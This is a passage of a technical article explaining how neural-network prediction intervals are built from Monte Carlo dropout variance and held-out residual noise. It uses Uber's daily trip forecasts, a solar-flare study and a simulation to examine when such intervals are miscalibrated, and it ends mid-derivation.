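# Prediction intervals from Monte Carlo dropout and residual noise: how they are built and when they are miscalibrated

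## How the interval is built

A prediction interval is a range of values meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability, such as 95%. For example, a bakery might forecast sales of 100 loaves tomorrow, with a 95% prediction interval of 90 to 110. The figure of 100 is called a point forecast, and the bakery cannot use it alone to decide how many spare loaves to bake. A neural network trained in the usual way, to minimise squared error, produces only point forecasts, so a forecaster who wants an interval has to build one around the network's output.

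One common way to build the interval starts by adding two variances. The first is the variance of the network's outputs when the forecaster runs the trained network many times on the same input, switching off randomly chosen units each time. This method is called Monte Carlo dropout, and *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) proposed it as a way to get uncertainty estimates from existing networks with little computation. The second variance is the network's mean squared error on past data not used to train it. The square root of the sum serves as the standard deviation of the forecast error. If the errors are treated as normally distributed, a 95% interval extends 1.96 of these standard deviations on each side of the forecast.

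### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

A prediction interval is for a single future observation, whereas a confidence interval is for a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the long-run average of Monday sales. Some textbooks use "confidence interval" for both, but Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, distinguishes the terms because they involve different kinds of probability statement.

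The difference in width can be large. Suppose the bakery's Monday sales vary around their average with a known standard deviation of 4 loaves, a variance of 16. After n Mondays, the observed average has a variance of 16/n, so a 95% confidence interval for the true average reaches 1.96 × 4/√n to either side. Next Monday's sales will differ from the observed average because the observed average is slightly off and because Mondays vary. The variance of that difference is 16 + 16/n. With four Mondays on record, the confidence interval is plus or minus 3.9 loaves and the prediction interval is plus or minus 8.8. With 400 Mondays, the confidence interval shrinks to plus or minus 0.4, but the prediction interval is still plus or minus 7.8, and more Mondays will not bring it below that.

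The 16/n term is model uncertainty, often called epistemic uncertainty. This is uncertainty about the forecasting function itself, which more data can reduce. The constant term, 16, is the noise level, or aleatoric uncertainty, which is the variance of outcomes around the true forecasting function. More data of the same kind cannot reduce it, but a new input, such as the weather forecast, might.

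Heskes, in *Practical confidence and prediction intervals*, pointed out that the width of a neural network's prediction interval depends on both the variance of the target and, especially with small data sets, the accuracy of the network's estimated mean. Heskes estimated that accuracy by training an ensemble of networks on random resamples of the data and measuring how much their predictions varied. Monte Carlo dropout replaces the ensemble with repeated runs of one network.

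### From dropout to Monte Carlo dropout

A neural network passes its input through layers of units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. Dropout is a training technique that draws a random 0 or 1 for each unit on every training example and sets the unit's output to zero if the draw is 0. The probability of drawing a 0 is the dropout rate. Papers differ in notation. In Gal and Ghahramani's formulas, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so a p of 0.9 is a dropout rate of 10%. Implementations often divide the remaining outputs by the probability of keeping a unit, so that the typical size of the output stays the same.

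Dropout first became popular as a guard against overfitting, in which a network memorises its training examples and forecasts new ones badly. It is normally turned off after training, so the finished network uses all its units and always returns the same output for the same input.

Monte Carlo dropout leaves the random switching on when the network forecasts. For a new input x, the steps are:

1. Draw a random set of units to switch off, run the network on x and record the output, f₁.
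2. Draw a fresh set and run the network on the same x again. Repeat until there are B outputs, f₁ to f_B.
3. Average the outputs to get the forecast: f̄ = (f₁ + … + f_B)/B.
4. Compute the dropout variance, the average squared distance from that mean: V = [(f₁ − f̄)² + … + (f_B − f̄)²]/B.

The network's weights do not change between runs, so the forecaster only needs to run B passes, which can be done in parallel, without retraining. Gal and Ghahramani interpret each random pattern of dropped units as a draw from an approximate Bayesian posterior, a distribution over the networks that fit the data. The calculation is the same whether or not one accepts this interpretation.

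Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 forward passes to draw smooth plots and got a reasonable estimate from 10. Zhu and Laptev (2017), in *Deep and Confident Prediction for Time Series at Uber*, found that a few hundred usually gave a stable estimate. The random error in the estimate falls in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of passes. If the outputs are roughly normal, the relative error of their standard deviation is about 1/√(2B), or 22% for 10 passes, 7% for 100 and 4% for 300.

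It helps to see what V depends on. Take a network whose forecast is the sum of contributions a₁ to a_K, one from each unit in its last hidden layer, and apply dropout to that layer alone at rate d, with the rescaling described above. With many passes, the dropout variance settles at

V = d/(1 − d) × (a₁² + … + a_K²).

If 100 units contribute 1 loaf each, the forecast is 100 loaves. A dropout rate of 5% gives V = 5.3, a standard deviation of 2.3 loaves, and a rate of 20% gives V = 25, a standard deviation of 5. If 400 units contribute a quarter of a loaf each, the forecast is still 100, but the standard deviation at the 20% rate halves to 2.5. The forecaster chooses both the dropout rate and the number of units, so the standard deviation depends on settings that do not measure anything about bread.

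Real networks can be less sensitive to the dropout rate than this toy example, because training adjusts the weights to the rate used. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on atmospheric carbon dioxide readings with dropout rates of 10% and 20%. In the networks with a tanh activation function, the two rates gave different uncertainty early in training but almost the same uncertainty once training had converged. Zhu and Laptev also found their estimates fairly stable across a range of rates. But with a dropout rate of zero, all the passes are identical, so V is zero however little data the network was trained on.

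### Why the two variances add

Write the future outcome as y = f(x) + ε. Here f(x) is the value of the true forecasting function at the input x, and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². The forecaster does not know f. A Bayesian treats the network's weights, W, as random, with a distribution that reflects how far the data have narrowed them down, and writes f_W(x) for the output that a given set of weights produces. The law of total variance, a general identity in probability theory, splits the variance of y in two:

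Var(y) = Var(E[y | W]) + E[Var(y | W)].

The expression E[y | W] stands for the mean of y when the weights are fixed. That mean is f_W(x), since the noise averages to zero. With the weights fixed, the only variation left in y is the noise, so Var(y | W) is σ². Substituting both gives the formula that Zhu and Laptev start from:

Var(y) = Var(f_W(x)) + σ².

The same result follows from expanding a square. Let m be the mean of f_W(x) over all plausible weights. The outcome differs from m by (f_W(x) − m) + ε, and the square of this difference is (f_W(x) − m)² + ε² + 2(f_W(x) − m)ε. The first term averages to the variance of f_W(x) and the second to the variance of the noise. The third averages to zero as long as the noise has mean zero for every setting of the weights.

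The method replaces Var(f_W(x)) with the dropout variance V and σ² with an estimate of the noise variance. The result is a reasonable estimate of the forecast error's variance only under some conditions.

The method requires the new outcome to come from the same process as the training data, as Zhu and Laptev stress. If a rival bakery opens across the road, for example, the past noise and the disagreement among dropout passes may not reflect the change.

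The noise also has to be unrelated to the model's own error. This holds for a new observation with independent noise, but not for a training example, because the network has partly fitted that example's noise and the cross term no longer vanishes. The condition can also fail in sales series. If an unexplained surge on Monday tends to carry over into Tuesday, Tuesday's noise is related to the Monday figure that the network received as input.

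Calvo-Pardo, Mancini and Olmo (2021), in *Ensemble Predictors for Deep Neural Networks*, split the forecast error into noise, estimation error and bias. Estimation error comes from fitting the weights to a finite sample. Bias arises when the network cannot represent the true function, however much data it gets. No variance captures bias, which shifts the whole interval up or down without widening it. Their interval therefore also depends on the assumption that bias is negligible.

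Finally, V has to approximate the variance of the function well. The derivation doesn't guarantee this, because the law of total variance holds for any distribution of weights the forecaster supplies. The toy network above shows how much of V can come from the dropout rate and the network's size.

### Where the noise term comes from

In its original form, Monte Carlo dropout took the noise level from the Bayesian model behind the network. Gal and Ghahramani add the inverse of a precision, τ, to the variance of the passes, and get the precision from the formula

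τ = p l² / (2Nλ).

Here p is the probability of keeping a unit and N is the number of training examples. The weight decay λ is the strength of the penalty on large weights that training adds to the squared error. The length-scale l expresses a prior belief about how fast the true function varies, with a shorter length-scale for a function that varies faster.

The formula for τ comes from matching two training objectives. A network with dropout minimises half its mean squared error plus λ times the sum of its squared weights. The Bayesian objective multiplies the sum of squared errors by τ/2 and the sum of squared weights by p l²/2. Dividing the Bayesian objective by τN turns its error term into half the mean squared error and the coefficient on the squared weights into p l²/(2τN). Setting this coefficient equal to λ and solving for τ gives the formula.

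The noise variance is the inverse of the model precision, or 2Nλ/(p l²). With 1,000 training examples (N), a weight decay (λ) of 0.0001, a keeping probability (p) of 0.8 and a length-scale (l) of 0.5, the noise variance is 1. Doubling the length-scale to 1 reduces it to 0.25. The calculation doesn't use forecast errors, so two forecasters with the same network and data can get noise variances that differ by a factor of four because they have different beliefs about smoothness. In the appendix to their paper, Gal and Ghahramani describe the length-scale as a value for the user to specify.

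This dependence was Zhu and Laptev's reason for dropping the formula. They wanted intervals that contain the outcome as often as promised, and forecasters rarely know the correct noise level in advance. Their replacement, which they developed for forecasts of daily trips at Uber, is the residual noise term, R. The forecaster sets aside M past observations, keeps them out of training, forecasts each of them and averages the squared errors:

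R = [(y₁ − f(x₁))² + … + (y_M − f(x_M))²]/M.

The observations have to be held out because the network has already fitted part of the noise in its training data, so its errors there are too small. Heskes had made the same switch from training to validation residuals for ensembles. Zhu and Laptev compute the residuals with dropout off, while Calvo-Pardo and colleagues measure them from the mean of the dropout passes.

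The contrast with the original method is smaller in practice than in theory. For their benchmark experiments, Gal and Ghahramani fixed the length-scale at 0.01 for most data sets and searched for the precision τ that gave the best log-likelihood on validation data. This score falls when the assumed noise is either too small for the errors or needlessly large, so held-out outcomes did influence their noise term. But the search also changed the network, since each trial value of τ implied a different weight decay. R has the practical advantage that a forecaster can compute it after training, for a network already in use.

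R is the same for every input, whether an ordinary Tuesday or Christmas Eve, whereas V changes with the input. R is also computed from held-out errors, which include the network's own mistakes as well as noise, so adding V to R counts some of the model's error twice. Finally, R averages squared errors without first subtracting their mean, so it is larger for a network that always forecasts too low. This widens the interval on both sides, even though the outcomes all lie above the forecasts.

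### The interval and what the normal quantile does

With V and R in hand, the prediction interval is

forecast ± z × η, where η = √(V + R).

Chatfield gives the same general form, the forecast plus or minus z times the square root of the error variance, for most prediction intervals computed in practice. The neural network method differs in how it estimates the variance.

Suppose the forecast is 100, the dropout passes have a standard deviation of 3 and the held-out errors have a root mean square of 4. Then V = 3² = 9, R = 4² = 16 and η = √(9 + 16) = 5. For a 95% interval, z is 1.96, so the interval is 100 ± 9.8, or 90.2 to 109.8. For a 90% interval, z is 1.645, so the interval is narrower, from 91.8 to 108.2.

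Now suppose that the true forecast error is normal, centred on zero, with a standard deviation of exactly 5. A forecaster who left out one of the terms would get a narrower interval, and it would contain the outcome less often:

| Standard deviation used | 95% interval | Share of outcomes inside |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout alone, 3 | 94.1 to 105.9 | 76% |
| Residual term alone, 4 | 92.2 to 107.8 | 88% |
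| Both, √(9 + 16) = 5 | 90.2 to 109.8 | 95% |

Adding the standard deviations instead of the variances would give 3 + 4 = 7 and an interval from 86.3 to 113.7, which would contain 99.4% of outcomes. That sum would be right only if the two errors were perfectly correlated. Independent errors partly cancel, so including the dropout term raises the half-width only from 7.8 to 9.8, even though that term alone would give a half-width of 5.9.

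The factor z converts a standard deviation into an interval with a chosen probability of containing the outcome. The variances measure the typical size of errors but not how often an error exceeds twice that size, so the method assumes a normal distribution. A standardised error is a forecast error divided by its η. If standardised errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, 95% of them lie between −1.96 and 1.96, and the 95% interval has exactly its stated coverage.

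If the errors are not normally distributed, the same z gives different probabilities, even if η is correct. For errors from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal, the intervals meant to hold 90%, 95% and 99% of outcomes hold 90.2%, 93.7% and 97.4%. The shortfall is largest for the 99% interval, and a forecaster who checked only the 90% interval would miss it. If the errors are spread evenly between two limits, the 90% interval holds 95% of outcomes and the 95% interval holds all of them. For any distribution with a finite variance, Chebyshev's inequality guarantees that an interval extending 1.96 standard deviations to either side of the mean holds at least 74% of outcomes.

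Chatfield names heavy tails and asymmetry as the departures from normality to look for. Occasional outliers can cause heavy tails. The remedy is to take the multiplier from the observed errors or from a heavier-tailed distribution than the normal. Asymmetry is common in quantities that cannot fall below zero and grow in percentage terms, and it makes a symmetric interval too long on one side and too short on the other.

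For Monte Carlo dropout, there is also a theoretical reason to doubt the normal shape. Each pass either keeps a unit or removes it, so the weights leading out of that unit switch between their trained values and zero. Gal and Ghahramani expect the resulting distribution of forecasts to have several peaks, and say that its mean and variance describe it only partially. This matters little when R is much larger than V, because the noise then determines the shape of the total error.

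### Taking quantiles of the dropout outputs

A forecaster could avoid assuming a normal distribution by sorting the B outputs and cutting off the extremes. With 1,000 passes, the 25th lowest and 25th highest outputs would mark the ends of a 95% interval. This method allows for skewed distributions and those with several peaks, but the interval leaves out the day-to-day noise in the bakery's sales, because each pass estimates only average sales under the given conditions. In the example above, if the outputs are normal, the quantiles fall at about 94.1 and 105.9, and the interval contains 76% of actual sales outcomes.

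Pourkamali-Anaraki (2025), in *Probabilistic Neural Networks (PNNs) with t-Distributed Outputs*, built intervals this way as a baseline for a new method, using 100 passes, a dropout rate of 20% and a target coverage of 90%. On artificial data with outliers and with noise that grew with the input, the intervals contained 78% of the test outcomes. On a data set of concrete strengths, median coverage was between 40% and 60%, depending on the size of the network.

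On a third data set, which records the academic performance of 10,000 students, the same method produced intervals that were too wide. They held between 97.4% and 99.7% of outcomes and were between 17 and 36 points wide on a scale of 10 to 100. In most configurations, a network that predicted the noise directly held about 90% of outcomes with intervals only about 7 points wide. Leaving out the noise should make an interval too narrow, so the spread of the dropout outputs must have been far larger than the error of the forecasts. At every depth that Pourkamali-Anaraki tried, adding units made these intervals narrower, as in the toy network. In a single hidden layer, going from 8 units to 32 cut the average width from 29.6 points to 17.2. The quantiles of the outputs thus depend on the network's design, and whether they hold 90% of outcomes is largely luck. Adding R would at least partly correct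 the intervals for concrete, but it would make those for the students even wider, since a variance cannot be negative.

### Coverage, width and sampling error

A forecaster judges an interval method by applying it to many cases with known outcomes and counting how many outcomes fall inside their intervals. The share that does is the empirical coverage, and the share that is meant to, for instance 95%, is the nominal coverage. The intervals are too narrow, or overconfident, if empirical coverage is below nominal, and too wide, or conservative, if it is above.

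Any interval can reach the nominal coverage if it is wide enough, so forecasters also report the average width and prefer the narrowest intervals that reach that coverage. In the 3-4-5 example, the width is 2 × 9.8 = 19.6. In an extreme case, Pourkamali-Anaraki's concrete-strength data, the strengths span about 80 units, but networks that assumed normal noise produced intervals with a median width of between 130 and 171 units.

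The 95% coverage applies to each forecast separately. If the bakery makes a 95% interval for each of the next twelve months and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one month's value falls outside its interval is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. Chatfield warns against confusing the coverage of a single forecast with the coverage of a whole set of forecasts. Intervals meant to contain all twelve values at once have to be much wider.

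Average coverage can also hide intervals that are too wide for some forecasts and too narrow for others. Conditional coverage is the coverage for a given kind of input or period, such as weekends or holidays. Suppose the noise variance is 4 on the quiet half of days and 28 on the busy half, so that R, the average, is 16. With V = 9 throughout, every interval is plus or minus 9.8. On quiet days the error has a standard deviation of √13 ≈ 3.6, and the intervals hold 99.3% of outcomes. On busy days the standard deviation is √37 ≈ 6.1, and they hold 89.3%. Overall coverage is 94.3%, close to the 95% target, but it is lower on the busy days, when most of the bakery's shortages occur.

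Empirical coverage is itself an estimate from a limited number of cases. If each of n independent outcomes falls inside its interval with probability c, the standard error of the observed share is

√(c(1 − c)/n).

If true coverage is 95%, the standard error of the observed coverage is 2.2 percentage points with 100 test cases and 0.7 points with 1,000. An observed coverage of 93% is unremarkable with 100 test cases but strong evidence of overconfidence with 1,000. Pourkamali-Anaraki's artificial data had 100 test cases and a target of 90%, so the standard error was 3 points. The dropout intervals covered 78%, four standard errors below the target, which is too far to attribute to chance. Two other methods in the same test reached 95%, less than two standard errors above the target, so that test alone cannot establish that they are conservative. Conditional coverage is even harder to measure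 because each group contains fewer cases. With ten holidays in the test period, the standard error at 95% true coverage is 6.9 points.

The standard error formula accounts only for random variation in the test sample. Retraining a network from a different random start also changes the intervals, which is why Pourkamali-Anaraki repeated the training 20 times for each design in most of the experiments. The formula also assumes that outcomes are independent, which is often false in time series. For example, a forecast that misses on Monday during a heatwave will probably miss on Tuesday too. If hits and misses came in blocks of five days, 500 test days would provide only as much information as 100 independent days. The standard error at 95% coverage would then be 2.2 percentage points, rather than the 1.0 that the formula gives for 500 cases.

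## Uber's daily trip forecasts

Zhu and Laptev developed the residual noise term in 2017 at the ride-hailing company Uber. Uber already had a neural network that forecast demand around holidays and other extreme events, but the network gave only point forecasts. When Uber used those forecasts to detect anomalies in its data, it got many false alarms on holidays, when the forecasts were least reliable. An interval that widened on those days could prevent some of the false alarms.

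### The data and the network

Zhu and Laptev tested their intervals on the number of trips completed each day in eight large cities in the United States and Canada. They trained the network on three years of data, computed R from the next four months and tested the intervals on the final eight months. The network predicted each day's trips from the previous 28 days.

Uber's researchers took the logarithm of every trip count and subtracted the first day's value from the rest of each 28-day window, so the network forecasts the proportional change since the first day. An output of 0.18 means about 20% more trips than on that day. An interval of plus or minus 0.10 on this scale runs from 9.5% below the forecast to 10.5% above it in trips. Converting back to trip counts keeps values in the same order, so coverage is the same on both scales.

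Uber used one network for all eight cities and did not tune it for any of them. It had done the same with its earlier holiday network because its data covered only a few New Year's Eves.

The network has two parts, an encoder and a prediction network. The encoder is a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which reads a series one step at a time and carries a summary of it forward. Zhu and Laptev first trained the encoder together with a decoder, a second LSTM that had to continue the series from the encoder's summary. This forces the summary to keep the main patterns of the past four weeks. They then removed the decoder and fed the summary, called an embedding, and external information such as holidays into the prediction network, which has three layers.

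The forecasts had an average error of 5.9%, measured as symmetric mean absolute percentage error (SMAPE), compared with 9.2% for a plain LSTM of similar size and 13.5% for a forecast that repeated the last day's count.

### Dropout in the encoder

The formula V + R assumes that the new day comes from the same process as the training data. Zhu and Laptev called the failure of this assumption model misspecification, and treated it as a third source of uncertainty alongside model uncertainty and noise. They used the encoder to account for it. An encoder trained on ordinary weeks should summarise an unfamiliar series less well. If dropout also switches off units in the encoder, each pass gives the prediction network a slightly different summary, which leads to a different forecast. An unusual input should then increase V.

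Their full procedure, Algorithm 2, is the one set out in the previous section. It keeps dropout on in both the encoder and the prediction network during the passes that give V, and turns it off in both for the forecasts that give R. A forecaster computes R once for each trained network, but V for every forecast. The algorithm has no separate term for misspecification and doesn't measure how far an input lies from the training data, so anything unusual that the encoder picks up can widen the interval only through V.

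### Coverage in the eight cities

Zhu and Laptev set the dropout rate to 5% in each layer and measured the coverage of the 95% intervals in three versions. The first used dropout in the prediction network only, the second added dropout in the encoder, and the third added R. The last column of this table converts the final coverage into days missed, out of the 263 test days that the percentages imply:

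| City | SMAPE | Prediction network only | With encoder | With encoder and R | Days missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 7.3 | 78.33% | 91.25% | 94.30% | 15 |
| Boston | 8.2 | 85.93% | 95.82% | 99.24% | 2 |
| Chicago | 6.1 | 71.86% | 80.23% | 90.49% | 25 |
| Los Angeles | 4.7 | 76.43% | 92.40% | 94.30% | 15 |
| New York City | 6.1 | 76.43% | 85.55% | 95.44% | 12 |
| San Francisco | 4.5 | 78.33% | 95.06% | 96.20% | 10 |
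| Toronto | 5.3 | 80.23% | 90.87% | 94.68% | 14 |
| Washington D.C. | 5.2 | 78.33% | 93.54% | 96.96% | 8 |
| Average | 5.9 | 78.23% | 90.59% | 95.20% | 12.6 |

With dropout only in the prediction network, the intervals were far too narrow. Adding dropout to the encoder raised average coverage by 12 percentage points, and adding the noise term brought coverage almost exactly to the target.

Zhu and Laptev attribute the 12-point rise to the encoder capturing misspecification. The averages can't establish that, because switching off more units generally makes the outputs vary more for every input, familiar or not. If the forecast errors were normal, the rise from 78.23% to 90.59% would correspond to a V about 1.8 times as large. In the toy network of the previous section, which has no encoder, raising the dropout rate from 5% to 9% produces the same increase. A better test would compare how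 much encoder dropout adds to V on ordinary days and on unusual ones.

Some evidence suggests that V rose on difficult days. Zhu and Laptev plotted η for six US holidays in the test period and found it much higher on New Year's Eve than on the others, which matched their experience that this is the hardest day to forecast. R is the same every day, so the difference came from V. But the plot doesn't show how much of the increase came from the encoder and how much from the prediction network, which also receives the holiday information and was trained on only three New Year's Eves. They also didn't publish coverage for holidays alone, so it is unclear whether the wider intervals were wide enough.

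Later work casts doubt on the premise that an encoder handles unfamiliar inputs badly. Autoencoders are networks that compress an input and then try to reproduce it, and users often treat a poor reproduction as a sign of an anomaly. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proved that linear autoencoders can reproduce some inputs perfectly at any distance from the training data, and found similar failures in non-linear ones. If all the training points lie on a diagonal line, the network can learn the line and reproduce a point a thousand times further along it. In trip data, the equivalent might be a familiar weekly pattern with swings several times the usual size.

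An encoder can also discard the feature that makes an input unusual. In experiments on image classifiers, *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that some features collapsed completely even when training required the network to reconstruct its input. Dropout in later layers can't recover information that the encoder has discarded. Neither result directly tests Uber's network, whose decoder continued the series instead of reconstructing it and whose intervals used the spread of forecasts, not reconstruction error. But both show that an encoder trained to summarise ordinary data may not respond to unusual data.

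In a later talk, *Detecting time series anomalies at Uber scale with recurrent neural networks*, Pasqua and Chen of Uber presented the same kind of interval and listed only model uncertainty and noise as sources of uncertainty.

### Boston and Chicago

Coverage averaged 95.20% across the eight cities, but Boston's intervals contained 99.24% of outcomes and Chicago's contained 90.49%. If the 263 days were independent and true coverage were 95%, the standard error would be 1.3 percentage points. Boston and Chicago are both more than three standard errors from the target, while the other six cities are all within one and a half.

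If the days are independent, chance is unlikely to explain both results. An interval with 95% coverage would miss two days or fewer in about one of every 6,500 such test periods, and 25 or more in about one of every 570. An extreme result is somewhat more likely among eight cities, but not enough to explain both. Dependence between days is a more serious concern. If misses came in five-day blocks, the standard error would be 3.0 percentage points and neither city would stand out. Errors in one-day-ahead forecasts are usually less persistent than that, but Zhu and Laptev did not report how their misses were spread over time.

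A noise term pooled over cities could make intervals too wide in some cities and too narrow in others, just as one R for quiet and busy days did in the bakery example. If forecast errors had a standard deviation of 4% in a steady city and 6% in a volatile one, intervals based on the pooled R alone would contain 98.8% of outcomes in the steady city and 90.4% in the volatile one.

Zhu and Laptev don't say whether they pooled R across the eight cities, and Uber's post about the work doesn't clarify this either. Algorithm 2 has a single validation set and a single network, which suggests one R for all eight, but they could equally have run it once per city.

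Even if R was pooled across cities, that can't be the whole explanation, because Boston already had the highest coverage and Chicago the lowest in both dropout-only versions, which don't include R. Boston also had the largest forecast errors of the eight cities (a SMAPE of 8.2%), so a pooled R would be too small for Boston and would lower its coverage. A couple of extreme days can't explain Boston's large average error either, because a single day's SMAPE can't exceed 200%, and two such days out of 263 would add only 1.5 points. V must have been unusually large in Boston, even relative to the errors there, and too small in Chicago. The published figures don't show why.

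Pooling causes a clearer problem in a recent application of the method to solar flares. Yi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Operational Solar Flare Peak Flux Nowcasting*, forecast a flare's peak X-ray intensity while the flare was still growing. They used an LSTM network, 100 dropout passes and one R for flares of every strength. With z set to 2, for a nominal coverage of 95.4%, the intervals contained 96.1% of all outcomes but only 83.8% of those for X-class flares, the strongest kind. Subtracting the stronger flares from the total gives coverage of about 97.3% for C-class flares, the weakest and most common in the data. X-class flares made up only 2.4% of the forecasts, so they barely affected the average, although they are the most likely to disrupt radio and satellites.

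The main cause was that the network badly underestimated strong flares at the start. Three minutes after onset, its forecasts for X-class flares were too low by a factor of about 18 on average, while R reflected the much smaller errors typical of weak flares. Including V raised X-class coverage by only 0.9 points. X-class coverage was also lower on flares from January 2025 to July 2026, at 84.2% compared with 96.2% overall, though the X-class figure is based on only 24 flares.

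The same cancellation occurs with intervals that don't use dropout. Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula*, tested TimesFM-3, a forecasting model that Google pretrained on a very large collection of time series, in 36 simulated scenarios. Its 80% intervals held 81% of outcomes overall, but between 58% and 92% in individual scenarios. They therefore also averaged the absolute deviations from 80% across scenarios and got 4.7 percentage points. The same calculation for Uber's eight cities gives an average deviation of 1.8 points from the 95% target, compared with about 1.1 expected from sampling error alone. The cities' overall average is off by only 0.2 points.

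A formal coverage guarantee may also hold only on average. *Conformal Prediction Intervals with Temporal Dependence* (2022) gives the example of intervals for patients' white blood cell counts, which can have the promised coverage for a random patient but much lower coverage for patients from a minority group.

### Why the noise term looks too small

The average coverages also give a rough estimate of R, assuming that the errors were normal and that all cities and days were alike. Zhu and Laptev did not make this calculation.

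Let s be the standard deviation of the forecast errors in the test months. Under a normal distribution, coverage of 90.59% means that the interval extended 1.67s to either side of the forecast. Dividing by 1.96 gives √V = 0.85s. With R included, coverage of 95.20% means that the interval extended 1.98s, so η = 1.01s. The noise term is what remains:

√R = √(1.01² − 0.85²) × s ≈ 0.54s.

√R was only about half as large as s, which is surprisingly small. Held-out errors include the model's own mistakes, so the two should be close if the validation months were as hard to forecast as the test months. The four validation months may have been easier, perhaps because they contained fewer holidays. Zhu and Laptev also chose the dropout rate that performed best on the validation set, which would make errors there slightly smaller than on new data.

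If R had matched the test errors, η would have been about 1.3s and the 95% intervals would have held 99% of outcomes. On this reading, the average was right because two errors offset each other. V added uncertainty that the held-out residuals should already have included, and R was too small because those residuals came from unusually easy months.

The figure of one half depends on the assumption that all days were alike, but V varied between cities and was much larger on New Year's Eve. Mixing wide and narrow intervals changes the relation between average width and coverage, as would heavy-tailed errors. The figure is therefore too uncertain to use as a correction, but it gives a forecaster a reason to compare the errors in the validation and test periods directly.

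### What miscalibration costs in anomaly detection

Uber wanted the intervals mainly for monitoring its millions of metrics. A natural rule is to send an alert when a metric falls outside its 95% interval. Computing V takes a few hundred passes per forecast, but Zhu and Laptev's implementation added less than ten milliseconds per metric.

Zhu and Laptev tested the alerts on 100 hand-labelled metrics, 17 of which contained true anomalies. The intervals caught all 17, a recall of 100%. Their precision, the share of alerts that were correct, was 80.95%, which corresponds to 17 correct alerts and four false ones. Zhu and Laptev also reported a 4% improvement in precision over the company's previous method across all of Uber's metrics.

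The sample is small, so although all 17 anomalies were detected, the true recall could be as low as 84% at the 95% confidence level. Precision also depends on how common anomalies are. Four false alerts among 83 normal metrics is a false alarm rate of 4.8%. If only 1% of metrics were anomalous, instead of 17%, the same rate would reduce precision to about 17%, even with perfect recall.

The test covered 30 one-minute forecasts for each metric. If each minute's value had an independent 5% chance of falling outside its 95% interval, 79% of the normal metrics would have triggered at least one alert. The false alarm rate was 4.8%, which is close to the 5% expected for a single forecast but far below 79%. The misses must have been heavily concentrated in a few metrics, the intervals must have been much wider than their nominal level, or the alert rule must have ignored some brief excursions. Good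 recall and precision therefore don't show that the intervals were calibrated.

Calibration still matters because it sets the balance between false alarms and missed outages. The table below shows how an alert system would perform with the coverage seen in Chicago and Boston, assuming normal errors. The last column is the chance of catching an outage that lowers a metric by three standard deviations of its forecast error.

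| Actual coverage | False alarms per 1,000 normal checks | Outages caught |
|---|---|---|
| 90.49%, as in Chicago | 95 | 91% |
| 95%, as intended | 50 | 85% |
| 99.24%, as in Boston | 8 | 63% |

An engineer responsible for Chicago would get almost twice as many false alarms as planned. An engineer in Boston would get fewer false alarms but would miss more than a third of these outages. Uber (2015) had described both problems in its account of Argos, its earlier monitoring tool. Thresholds set too tight produced hundreds of false alarms a day, and engineers learned to ignore them, while loose thresholds left faults undetected for long periods. Uber considered missed outages the worse problem, so Boston's error would be more serious than Chicago's, even though Boston's coverage is higher.

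At Uber's scale, even a well-calibrated 95% interval produces too many false alarms to be the sole basis for paging an engineer. One check of a million healthy metrics would put 50,000 of them outside their intervals, and each percentage point of lost coverage would add 10,000. To handle this, Argos passed its outliers to a second, slower program that analyzed several metrics together to determine whether there was an outage. Pasqua and Chen proposed adjusting the confidence level to make detection more or less sensitive. That works predictably only if the intervals are calibrated at the chosen level for each metric. Otherwise, a single setting would cause constant false alarms for some metrics and almost no alerts for others.

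## A simulation where the true noise is known

Zhu and Laptev could count how many days fell inside their intervals, but they could not compare R with the true noise in daily trips, which is unknown. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the noise level. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues simulated data from two processes and compared dropout intervals with intervals from two kinds of ensemble.

### The two processes and the three methods

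Each process had five correlated inputs and supplied 1,200 training points and 300 test points. The outcome of the first process was a weighted sum of the inputs and three products of input pairs, plus normal noise with a variance of 1. Calvo-Pardo and colleagues call this process linear, despite the products, and forecast it with a network with one hidden layer of five units. The outcome of the second, nonlinear process came from a small neural network with hidden layers of three and two units, plus noise with a variance of 0.49. The forecasting network had the same shape, so in principle it could have matched the process exactly.

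The dropout intervals used the formula V + R, with 30, 50 or 70 passes. The bootstrap trained the same numbers of networks on random resamples of the data, as Heskes had done. The third method, the "extra-neural network" that the study proposed, draws a random dropout pattern for each network before training and keeps it fixed, which produces an ensemble of separate, slightly different networks. To keep the comparison independent of tuning, the researchers fixed all the settings in advance.

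In the results table, p is the probability of keeping a unit, so a p of 0.995 is a dropout rate of 0.5%. The rows labelled "Cov" give the share of test points outside the intervals, so an entry of 0.04 for the 95% interval means 96% coverage.

### Coverage at five dropout rates

This table converts the results for the linear process with 30 passes into dropout rates and coverage:

| Dropout rate | Mean squared error | 90% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
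|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 3.0 | 93% | 96% | 98% |
| 1% | 3.0 | 93% | 96% | 99% |
| 5% | 4.2 | 98% | 99% | 100% |
| 10% | 4.0 | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| 20% | 7.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At dropout rates of 0.5% and 1%, the intervals' coverage was close to nominal. At 20%, almost no points fell outside even the 90% interval. A miss rate that rounds to zero means that at most one of the 300 points fell outside the interval. Results with 50 and 70 passes were similar.

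The forecasts got worse as the dropout rate rose. With five hidden units and a rate of 20%, all five stay on in only a third of the passes, so the network has to learn a function that still works when one or two are missing. The intervals widened faster than the errors grew, so the larger errors did not lead to more misses.

### Counting the model's error twice

The derivation of the interval adds the model's variance to the variance of the noise. But R estimates more than the noise. Write f̂(x) for the trained network's forecast. Its error on a new observation has three parts: the noise, the bias (the gap between the true function and the average forecast over many training runs), and the deviation of this particular network from that average. The deviation averages to zero over training runs and the new noise is unrelated to the network, so the cross terms vanish when the error is squared:

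E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + bias² + Var(f̂(x)).

R estimates the whole right-hand side. Adding V, an estimate of the last term, counts the model's variance twice.

Zhu and Laptev gave nearly the same equation. Assuming an unbiased network, they showed that the expected value of R is

E(R) = σ² + Var(f̂(x′)),

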